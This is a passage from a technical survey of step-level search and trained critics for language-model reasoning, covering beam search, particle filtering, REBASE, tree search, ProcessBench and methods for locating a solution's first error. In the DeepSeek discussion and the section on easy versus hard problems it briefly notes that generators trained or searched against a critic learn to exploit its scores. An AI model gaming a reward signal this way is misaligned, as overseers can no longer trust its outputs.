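| Signals used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one program, no search) | 72.0% |
| C, the model's judgment of the step | 74.5% |
| P, the probability of the text | 77.1% |
| Both | 80.2% |

(The paper's main formula would make λ = 1 leave only P, but its discussion of this experiment says that λ = 1 leaves only C. An appendix prints the formula with the exponents exchanged. The table follows the signals that the discussion names.)

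More than half of the 8.2-point gain came from searching with the generator's own probabilities, without any judgment of correctness. Adding C brought only another 3.1 points, even though C was better than P at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. This may be because C also gives high scores to true steps that make no progress, while P favours steps that usually come next in a solution.

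C was also sensitive to details that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, one person uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn and another uses half. One program adds the fractions, stores the result as "total_yards", and multiplies it by 364. It gets the right answer, 273, but the misleading name lowered its C scores. In commonsense questions, cautious phrases such as "it seems" also lowered C scores.

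### A separate critic for each step

Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's self-assessment with a small trained critic. Their method, Deductive Beam Search, samples n next steps for each partial solution and keeps the m with the highest running product of critic scores. This selection is deterministic and does not use the generator's probabilities.

The critic judges whether a step follows from the question and the earlier steps. Zhu and colleagues trained it without human labels by introducing errors into correct solutions in three ways. In one example, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream, so the correct step is that he had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars after lunch.

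- For a grounding error, a program swaps in a wrong number: 10 × 4 = 40.
- For a logic error, it uses a later step too early: Randy began with 20 + 10 = 30 dollars, before anything has established the 20.
- For an irrelevant step, it copies a line from another problem, here one about cookies.

The critic learned to score the correct step above each damaged one by a set margin. In a second stage, Llama-2-7B wrote ten possible steps at a time, and the researchers used the critic to pick one that was probably wrong. These steps replaced the artificial grounding errors, so the critic also learned from mistakes a language model might make.

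The researchers then tested the critic on 500 sets of ten steps, each with one reference step and nine written by Llama-2-7B. The critic ranked the reference step first in 41% of the sets and among the top five in 86%, compared with 32% and 67% for ChatGPT. Keeping five candidates is therefore much less likely to discard the reference step than keeping one, though the risk remains in every round.

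With m = 5 and n = 10, accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

| Generator | One solution | Deductive Beam Search | Majority vote | Search with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.6% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 41.7% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| ChatGPT | 68.8% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

A single solution from the search beat the vote with the two smaller generators but lost to it with the two stronger ones. Combining the search with voting was always best, but it improved on the vote alone by only 2 to 4 points. For Llama-2-7B, the search used about 4.0 million tokens on the whole test set, twice as many as a vote among ten solutions. With m = 1, the search used 1.4 million tokens, fewer than the vote, and still reached 29.3%.

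Zhu and colleagues also reran Xie's method. With Llama-2-7B it scored 21.8%, slightly below a single greedy solution. With ChatGPT it scored 71.3% using 12 million tokens, while Deductive Beam Search scored 75.9% using 5 million. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and this Llama model was smaller than the one Xie and colleagues used. Still, the result is plausible, because Weng and colleagues had also found that self-verification didn't help small models, and a separate critic doesn't depend on the generator's ability to judge itself.

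### Later tests

These experiments are now dated. OpenAI had withdrawn Codex by the time Xie and colleagues compared how much computation the methods used, so they used Llama-2 instead. Their paper lists GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, well above their best result with search. They couldn't apply their method to GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide its token probabilities.

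A later comparison, in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to both methods. It tested them on a broad exam, a set of difficult science questions and two logic datasets. Each search kept three partial solutions and sampled two next steps for each, while the vote used six solutions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
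|---|---|---|
| One solution | 32.3% | 44.3% |
| Deductive Beam Search | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Xie's method | 35.5% | 45.1% |
| Majority vote | 36.7% | 47.2% |
| Informativeness search | 39.4% | 48.3% |

Both older searches did worse on average than a simple vote. The critic for Deductive Beam Search was trained on arithmetic, which may explain part of its poor result. The method in the last row, which the researchers developed, starts from the probability of the text, favours steps that draw on neglected earlier conclusions, and filters out steps that repeat what the solution has already established. It doesn't estimate correctness. Its success suggests that wasted steps were a large part of the problem for these small models, and a critic that scores only correctness will not remove them.

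Researchers still use step-level beam search with current reasoning models, but with trained critics. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) regularly drop the lowest-scoring solutions and branch from the highest-scoring ones, with no random draw. Because scores for early steps are unreliable, a solution must reach a minimum length before the system can branch from it.

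*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) also selects at random, using a related method called particle filtering. It draws the survivors with replacement, so the same partial solution can fill several places. In the cookie example at τ = 0.1, two draws with replacement would both pick the top candidate with probability 0.49. The copies can still diverge, because the generator samples the next step separately for each.

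Drawing at random doesn't fully protect a search from bad early scores. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, 2025) found that critics often give early steps overconfident scores, so particle filtering commits too soon and discards solutions that might have been correct. Giannone's method monitors how varied the partial solutions are and, when variety falls, adjusts the draw to preserve it. Xie's schedule instead lowers τ by the same factor after every step, even if the surviving partial solutions are already nearly identical.

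## Step-by-step search guided by trained critics

A trained critic can guide a beam search without any random draw among the partial solutions. In 2023 Yu and colleagues searched this way with the value model described earlier:

1. The generator writes K possible first steps.
2. The critic scores them, and the program keeps the b with the highest scores.
3. The generator writes K/b next steps for each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
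4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the survivors are complete, then returns the one with the highest final score.

With K = 20 and b = 5, the program keeps 5 of the 20 candidates in every round and generates four continuations of each. If b equals K, the program drops nothing and the method becomes best-of-N. If b is 1, the search follows a single solution and can't recover when the critic gives a bad step the highest score.

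### Value and correctness in unfinished solutions

A critic that judges only correctness can fail to guide such a search. In the Game of 24 puzzle from an earlier section, the numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 9. The steps "9 − 8 = 1" and "9 − 5 = 4" are both correct, but the first leaves 1, 2 and 5, which can't make 24, while the second leaves 2, 4 and 8, which can. A correctness critic should give both steps the highest score, while a value model should prefer the second. The difference matters less once a solution is complete, because the critic can then check whether the last line equals 24.

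Yu and colleagues compared three critics for guiding Llama2-7B: one trained on whether each step was correct, one trained on whether each step was correct and helpful, and their own value model. On Game of 24, the value model and the correct-and-helpful critic guided the search well, but the correctness critic failed. The labels for "correct" and for "correct and helpful" agreed on only 56.9% of steps.

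On GSM8K the two sets of labels agreed on 98.6% of the steps, and the choice of critic hardly mattered. With K = 20, 65.8% of finished solutions had the right answer using the value model, 65.9% using the correctness critic and 67.4% using the third critic. So the argument for value is sound, but it matters in practice mainly for tasks where correct steps often don't lead to the right answer.

The next table compares the value-guided search with an outcome reward model that chose among K finished solutions.

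| Task and generator | K | Choosing at the end | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 100 | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 20 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 100 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 20 | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 100 | 84.7% | 84.7% |

The search's lead shrank in every case as K grew. The figures also slightly overstate the search's performance, because Yu and colleagues report only the best value of b for each K.

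### GRACE

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, built a search around a correctness critic. The generator proposes several next steps, and the program keeps the single step with the highest

(1 − β) log P + β D,

where P is the probability the generator gives to the step, D is the critic's score and β sets the balance. This is the same idea as Xie's product of probability and confidence, written in logarithms, but D comes from a separately trained model of only about 340 million parameters.

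To train the critic, Khalifa and colleagues sampled solutions with wrong final answers and lined each one up with a reference solution, using an algorithm that allows for missing and extra steps. They then compared the intermediate results. If the reference has 96 ÷ 16 = 6 where the sample has 96 ÷ 4 = 24, the two steps form a training pair, and the critic learns to score the first above the second by a set margin. They also tried damaging correct steps artificially, as Zhu and colleagues did in their first training stage, but this didn't help because the damaged steps were too easy to spot and didn't resemble the generator's real mistakes.

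Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows. Each vote used 40 solutions for FLAN-T5 and 20 for LLaMA.

| Method | FLAN-T5-Large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| Search by P alone (β = 0) | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GRACE, one solution | 34.3% | 16.2% |
| Majority vote | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| GRACE with a vote | 36.3% | 30.9% |

Searching by probability alone added almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain came from the critic. In Xie's experiments with the much larger Codex, by contrast, probability alone produced more than half of the gain. The critic also helped LLaMA even though it had been trained on FLAN-T5's errors.

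### Looking ahead

A search can also estimate a step's value by letting the generator continue for a few more steps and scoring the result. For example, a short continuation of "each batch has 24 cookies" might reach "so each person eats 24", which any good critic would score low. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this lookahead search in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. The generator writes up to k further steps from each candidate at temperature 0, and the critic's score at the end becomes the candidate's score. With k = 0, this is ordinary beam search.

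Lookahead multiplies the computation a search needs by k + 1, so a search with 64 candidates and k = 3 uses as much as an ordinary search with 256. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of computation. Their critic was already a value model, so it had less to gain from looking ahead than a correctness critic would.

### Easy problems, hard problems and large budgets

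The same experiments became the standard reference on when beam search beats best-of-N. Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model now long out of date, on the 500 problems of MATH500. They first trained a critic on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions that the critic scored highly. They suspect this happened because the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differ too much from PaLM 2's, so they switched to labels from sampled completions of PaLM 2's own solutions.

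Beam search and best-of-N got the same budget of N generated solutions, up to 256, and both chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote. Beam search was clearly more accurate with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N.

The researchers then sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

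Snell and colleagues attribute the pattern to the critic's errors. On easy problems the generator often finds a right solution unaided, so a stronger search mostly amplifies any misleading features the critic has learned to reward. Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. This is the over-optimisation described in an earlier section, except that a search applies the critic's errors in every round instead of once. On harder problems the generator rarely reaches the right answer unaided, so guidance can help more.

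A system that picks the best search settings for each difficulty level could nearly match best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, such as 16 solutions instead of 64. But Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends the comparison to more models and finds that the best strategy also depends heavily on the generator and the critic, so a developer can't simply copy the settings that worked for PaLM 2.

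### Searches that lose every good path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined what happens as a critic-guided search grows. They used two 7B generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided each with a value model and with a step critic trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. They considered K = 8b candidates per round and finished each search with b solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and compared it with that of the same number of solutions sampled without a critic.

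With one finished solution, guided search was far ahead of plain sampling. On GSM8K, the step critic gave it a lead of over 20 percentage points with either generator. Plain sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. Plain sampling also led the search guided by the value model by about 10 points on GSM8K at 32 solutions. On MATH, plain sampling overtook the value-guided search at 4 solutions, and at 32 it led by about 20 points over search with the value model and nearly 30 over search with the step critic.

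The table shows the search's lead or deficit in coverage for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. For the last two rows, the researchers left the level in question out of the training data.

| Level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | Step critic, 1 solution | Step critic, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
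| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, the step critic did worse than the value model in every row. This may be weak evidence about the two kinds of critic, because the researchers found that the Math-Shepherd labels were noisy and some were missing.

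The deficits grow with difficulty, whereas Snell and colleagues found that search helped most on fairly hard problems. The two results are compatible because Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one selected answer, not coverage. Coverage benefits from variety, which search deliberately reduces. The candidates a search keeps may all descend from the same first step, while plain samples are independent of each other. In the 2023 experiments on GSM8K, guidance raised the share of finished solutions that were correct from under 35% to over 65%. A higher share of correct solutions can make it easier to choose a correct answer by vote or with a critic, even if the solutions cover fewer problems.

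Coverage is the right measure when an exact check is available, as in formal theorem proving, because the system can then find the one correct solution in the pool.

The search also uses more compute than plain sampling for the same number of finished solutions. A search that ends with 32 solutions generates and scores 256 candidates in each round, so the generator writes roughly eight times as much text as it would for 32 plain samples. With equal compute, plain sampling would overtake the search even earlier.

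To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang looked at the value-guided searches that failed, with b = 8 and K = 64. They called a partial solution workable if at least one of several sampled completions reached the right answer. They checked whether the generator had failed to produce a workable partial solution at some step, or the critic had failed to keep one. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the critic had discarded every workable partial solution at some point. Like the hard labels in Math-Shepherd, this test can miss a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, particularly on GSM8K, where the researchers sampled only four completions. Still, the proportions are similar on MATH, where they sampled 16.

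Small errors compound quickly in such a search. If the critic keeps at least one workable path in 97% of rounds, the search still has one after ten rounds only 74% of the time. Plain sampling doesn't have this limit because it doesn't discard partial paths.

Giving the critic more candidates did not solve this. Raising the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256 meant that more problems had a workable one, but the critic's success at keeping a workable step barely improved and sometimes fell. Failures were most common when few of the candidates were workable, which is when a search would be most useful.

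### Relying less on the ranking

Yu, Li and Wang drew the survivors at random, giving each candidate a chance proportional to exp(score/τ), as in the previous section. Compared with always keeping the top eight, this raised the share of rounds in which at least one workable path survived by the following number of percentage points.

| Problems | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
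| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Level 4, not in training | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Level 5, not in training | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

In the last column, τ = 10, so a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, and the critic's scores barely affect the draw. Yet eight candidates chosen this way, nearly at random, were more likely to include a workable one than the critic's top eight. One likely reason is that the top eight often resemble each other and fail together. The experiment measured single rounds, so it doesn't show that a nearly random search would end with better answers.

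The researchers also tried completing each partial solution once and using the critic's score for the completed solution. This raised the share by 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on the unseen Level 4 problems, less than the random draw did, and it requires generating far more text.

Particle filtering, introduced in the previous section, builds a whole search on random draws. Puri and colleagues argue that a search for the highest-scoring solution is most exposed to the critic's errors, because those errors are likely to determine which solution scores highest. Their method instead tries to sample solutions in proportion to

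P(solution) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

where P is the generator's probability and each r is the critic's estimate of the chance that a step is acceptable. A high score makes a partial solution more common in the pool without letting it take over at once. In the algorithm as printed, the chance of drawing a partial solution is proportional to exp(r), so a score of 0.95 is only 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as a score of 0.10. But the advantage compounds. If the gap persists for five rounds, the better line ends up with about 70 times as many copies on average.

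The main rival in their tests was DVTS, which runs several separate beam searches so that a single misleading score can't take over the entire pool. Every method except greedy decoding generated 64 solutions per problem and used the same 7B critic. Accuracy on MATH500 was:

| Generator | Greedy | Score-weighted vote | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
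| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering needed only 8 solutions to match the accuracy of DVTS using 32 solutions with the 1B Llama model and 128 with the 8B model. Its lead was much smaller with the two Qwen models, which were trained for mathematics and already solved most of the problems.

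Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, spread the effort by score without a random draw. Their method, REBASE, gives each partial solution a number of continuations equal to

W = round(B · exp(R/T) / Σ exp(R/T)),

where R is the critic's score, B is the number of continuations available in the round, T is a temperature and the sum covers all the partial solutions. When a solution is complete, B falls by one.

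The next table shows how three methods would share four continuations among partial solutions with hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Method | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search keeping two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| REBASE, T = 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REBASE, T = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Particle filtering, on average | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

REBASE takes the size of the gaps between scores into account, while beam search only considers which candidates make the cutoff. If the cutoff falls between 0.7 and 0.5, beam search treats candidates scored 0.9 and 0.7 equally and drops one scored 0.5. At a low temperature, REBASE favours the highest-scoring candidate more strongly than beam search does, and at a high temperature it keeps every candidate.

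Wu and colleagues compared REBASE with plain sampling on MATH500, using a score-weighted vote for both. Compute is in units of 10¹⁴ operations per problem.

| Generator | Sampling | Compute | REBASE, 32 solutions | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 solutions) | 8.70 | 45.0% | 1.36 |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 solutions) | 10.0 | 46.8% | 1.48 |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 solutions) | 12.1 | 49.2% | 7.08 |

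REBASE was more accurate with between a sixth and a seventh of the compute for the 7B models, and a little over half for the 34B model. These figures appear to count only the generator. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, they equal about 280 tokens per sampled solution for both Llemma models, with no compute left over for the 34B critic. Reading a 7B model's text with that critic would take about five times as much compute as generating it. Both methods need the critic, so the comparison between them probably still holds, but both use more compute than the table shows.

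Wu and colleagues also prove that the accuracy of a vote over plain samples approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, whether or not the critic weights the votes. The limit depends on how often the generator reaches each answer. A search changes which solutions enter the vote, which can raise the limit. In their experiments on MATH, the accuracy of REBASE levelled off later than that of sampling, and at a higher value. REBASE had a clear advantage on problems at Levels 3 to 5 and almost none on easier ones.

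### Tree search and DeepSeek's early attempts

Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, keeps the whole tree of partial solutions and can go back to any of them. It repeatedly picks the next step a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the estimated value of the step, N(s) is the number of visits to the current partial solution, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the step and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a partial solution 20 times. A step with a value of 0.8 after 16 tries gets 1.23, and a step with a value of 0.6 after 4 tries gets 1.47, so the search tries the second one again. Neglected steps thus get another chance, which protects against a bad first score.

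Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses a lot of compute because it generates many continuations only to estimate values. In tests by Wu and colleagues, MCTS did worse than plain sampling at every compute budget and left many solutions unfinished.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists both step critics and MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the model's development, gives the reasons for abandoning step critics. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge. A generator trained against a critic's scores also learns to exploit them, and retraining the critic in response takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the model's predecessor, using simple rules that checked the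 final answer and the format.

*DeepSeek-R1* notes that in MCTS, the number of possible continuations grows far faster for text than for chess. The value model guides every step of the search, so its quality directly affects the generated text, but a good one is hard to train. DeepSeek had hoped to use the search to produce training data, train the generator and value model on that data, and repeat, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero improved by playing against itself.

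According to this account, a step critic is good at ranking finished answers and can assist a guided search, and MCTS can improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand. These methods failed in large-scale training, where the benefit did not justify the extra computation and the search did not lead to steady self-improvement. People sometimes cite the account as evidence that step critics don't work, which is a broader claim than it supports.

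### Newer critics and reasoning models

The study by Chen and colleagues, presented at AAAI-26, is more favourable to search. They trained step critics from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters. Accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly. With 400,000 examples from each source, a filtered mixture of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd produced a better critic than either collection alone. The filter kept only solutions where several language models agreed on the location of the error.

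On mathematics problems with a large generation budget, MCTS was the most accurate method, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority vote. When the researchers limited running time instead, best-of-N was the most accurate at short limits, but MCTS overtook it at longer ones. The time-limited test is fairer because it counts the time MCTS spends generating text it later discards.

These rankings contradict the earlier findings that MCTS loses to plain sampling and that beam search loses its lead with a large budget. Better critics are a plausible explanation, since most of the failures described above came from the critic's mistakes. But the studies also differ in their generators and search implementations, and none varied only the critic while comparing search methods with equal compute.

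There is little evidence on whether step search still helps models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues tested one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on four sets of programming tasks. The table gives average accuracy across the four sets, calculated from the paper's results, with critics built on the 72B model.

| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Critic trained on mathematics | Critic trained on code |
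|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics critic's lead over the vote was 4.7 points for the smallest generator, 2.4 for the larger one and 1.1 for the reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. On BigCodeBench, one of the four sets, both critics did slightly worse than the vote with QwQ. The paper describes its evaluation as best-of-N, so the table measures how much a critic adds when choosing among finished programs, not at each step. QwQ is also an early reasoning model, well behind current ones.

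Step search may be harder with such models because they often correct their own mistakes, and Lee and colleagues found that step critics do badly on solutions with such corrections. During a search, the critic may drop a solution that the generator was about to repair, and longer solutions give it more chances to do so. A value model can in principle allow for these repairs, but only if it has learned how often this generator recovers.

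## How well scores locate errors

A single score for a whole solution can't show where the solution went wrong, because different patterns of error can produce the same score (the many-to-one argument). Suppose a solution's score is the product of its step scores. Seven steps that each score 0.9 give 0.478, and so do six steps that score 1.0 and one that scores 0.478. The first set of scores indicates mild doubt about every step, and the second indicates serious doubt about one. Using the minimum instead of the product separates these two solutions (0.9 and 0.478), but it doesn't locate the weak step, since the minimum is 0.478 whether that step is the second or the sixth.

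### What one number can carry

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, state the argument in terms of information theory:

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R).

I(R; Z) measures how much the critic's feedback, R, reveals about Z, the guidance that would correct the reasoning. It can't exceed H(R), the entropy of the feedback, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail reward. The first error in a seven-step solution can be in any of the seven steps, or there may be no error. Telling these eight cases apart takes three bits if they are equally likely, so a pass-or-fail reward can't locate the error.

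The bound is less restrictive for other kinds of score. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals has 1,001 possible values, or almost ten bits, so a critic could in principle encode the step number in the last digit. Critics don't do this because they are trained to estimate quality, and two equally good solutions should get the same score. If a critic instead scores each of seven steps as right or wrong, the scores can hold seven bits, and the first "wrong" gives the location of the error.

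STRIDE's critic writes an analysis of each step and ends it with "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT". A program takes the first "INCORRECT" as the point of failure, so it needs only the one-bit verdict for each step.

A step score doesn't show what kind of error a step contains. In an example from the paper, one solution follows 2x + 5 = 13 with 2x = 13 + 5 and another jumps straight to x = 3, and both steps score 0.2. A written comment can also miss the main error. The paper's sample comment on the second solution objects to the missing algebra but doesn't mention that x should be 4.

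### Reading a location from step scores

A program can locate an error by choosing either the first step that scores below a cutoff or the step where the score drops most. The table shows the results of both rules for hypothetical five-step solutions, with a cutoff of 0.5.

| Case | Step scores | True first error | Below 0.5 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error | 0.97, 0.95, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
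| Sound but unusual second step | 0.75, 0.46, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| High scores after the error | 0.95, 0.93, 0.55, 0.94, 0.92 | 3 | None | 3 |
| Score falls late | 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.55, 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| No error | 0.97, 0.96, 0.90, 0.95, 0.96 | None | None | 3 |

Picking the step where the score drops most works better in the second and third rows, but this method always picks a step, even in a solution with no errors. It therefore needs its own cutoff for how large a drop must be to count as an error. It also can't pick the first step unless the critic also scores the question by itself.

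High scores after a fatal error are common because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution to the problem of finding an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets −28°. The next step is cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true. A critic that judged only that step would give it a high score, but the correct angle is 152°.

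The best cutoff also varies between critics. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose cutoffs for three existing types of step critic by testing the critics on MATH solutions with marked errors. The cutoffs ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, and for two of the three types the best value changed with the underlying language model. A developer who has no solutions with marked errors can't tune the cutoff this way.

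A better cutoff mostly reduces false alarms. With a cutoff chosen on GSM8K, a 7B critic from Skywork accepted only 31.9% of the correct solutions to a set of olympiad problems. When Zheng and colleagues used the best cutoff for that set instead, the critic accepted 48.1%. But the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first error rose only from 17.9% to 18.9%.

Changing the cutoff can't locate an error correctly if the score drops only after the step where the error occurs. A value model can correctly give a high score to a mistake that the generator usually repairs, so the scores in the fourth row could be perfectly accurate as values and still place the error at step 5.

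Jia and colleagues accidentally trained a critic that couldn't locate errors at all. They trained it on final answers alone, taking the highest error score in a solution as the prediction for the whole. Since the last prefix contains the complete solution, the critic learned to give a meaningful score only for that prefix. Such a critic might still rank finished solutions well.

### The ProcessBench test

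ProcessBench, which earlier sections used to compare critics, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain competition problems up to olympiad level. A critic has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The test ignores steps after the first error because it is often debatable whether a step that reasons correctly from a wrong number is correct.

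Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise marked the errors in ProcessBench. Three read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. The location of the first error is evidently a matter of judgment in many solutions, and ProcessBench leaves out the most disputed ones.

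Half of the solutions from each source have the right final answer. Of these, 3.5% contain an error for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, so not all of the flawed solutions reached the right answer by luck. Even so, a right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on a hard problem than on an easy one.

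The F1 score on this test is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

F1 = 2AB / (A + B),

where A is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names the exact step, and B is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The ordinary average would be a respectable 57.8, while the F1 is 26.8. A critic that accepts everything gets 0. Naming the step next to the error earns nothing.

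The table gives some of the 2024 results. Each prompted critic is an ordinary language model told to check the solution paragraph by paragraph. The last column is the average across all four sources.

| Critic | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Step critic | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B | Step critic | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | Step critic | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
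| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that step critics typically did worse than the best prompted critics and lost more accuracy on hard problems. But most of the best prompted critics were much larger than the step critics. When the underlying model was the same, the step critic did better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 when prompted and 56.5 after training on the human labels in PRM800K.

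The open models also had the benefit of a vote among eight checks. With a single check at temperature 0, QwQ-32B-Preview averages only 49.1, which is below the PRM800K critic. (GPT-4o and o1-mini got their results with one check each.)

Writing out the check still has a clear advantage when the critic reasons well. On the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview tested the false identity at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the paragraph with the error.

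Later step critics have done much better, and the best in the earlier comparison with GenPRM scored about 80. Those models are well over a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

### Training critics to find the first error

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a critic specifically to predict where a solution first goes wrong. They call the method Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). (This is the critic that *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, mentioned in an earlier section, improved by adding outcome labels.) For each step t, the critic estimates h(t), the chance that the solution goes wrong at that step if it has been sound so far. The chance that the first error is at step t is then

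p(t) = h(t) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)),

and the chance that there is no error in T steps is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

uPRM makes the same calculation with the probabilities of plus and minus signs. The calculation also separates the two solutions at the start of this section if their scores are read as 1 − h(t) and the fourth step is the weak one.

| First error | Seven steps at 0.9 | Six at 1.0, one at 0.478 |
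|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0.073 | 0.522 |
| Step 5 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Step 6 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Step 7 | 0.053 | 0 |
| None | 0.478 | 0.478 |

Both solutions have the same chance of being entirely sound, but the most likely verdict is no error for the first and an error at step 4 for the second. Multiplying the step scores into a single number loses this difference.

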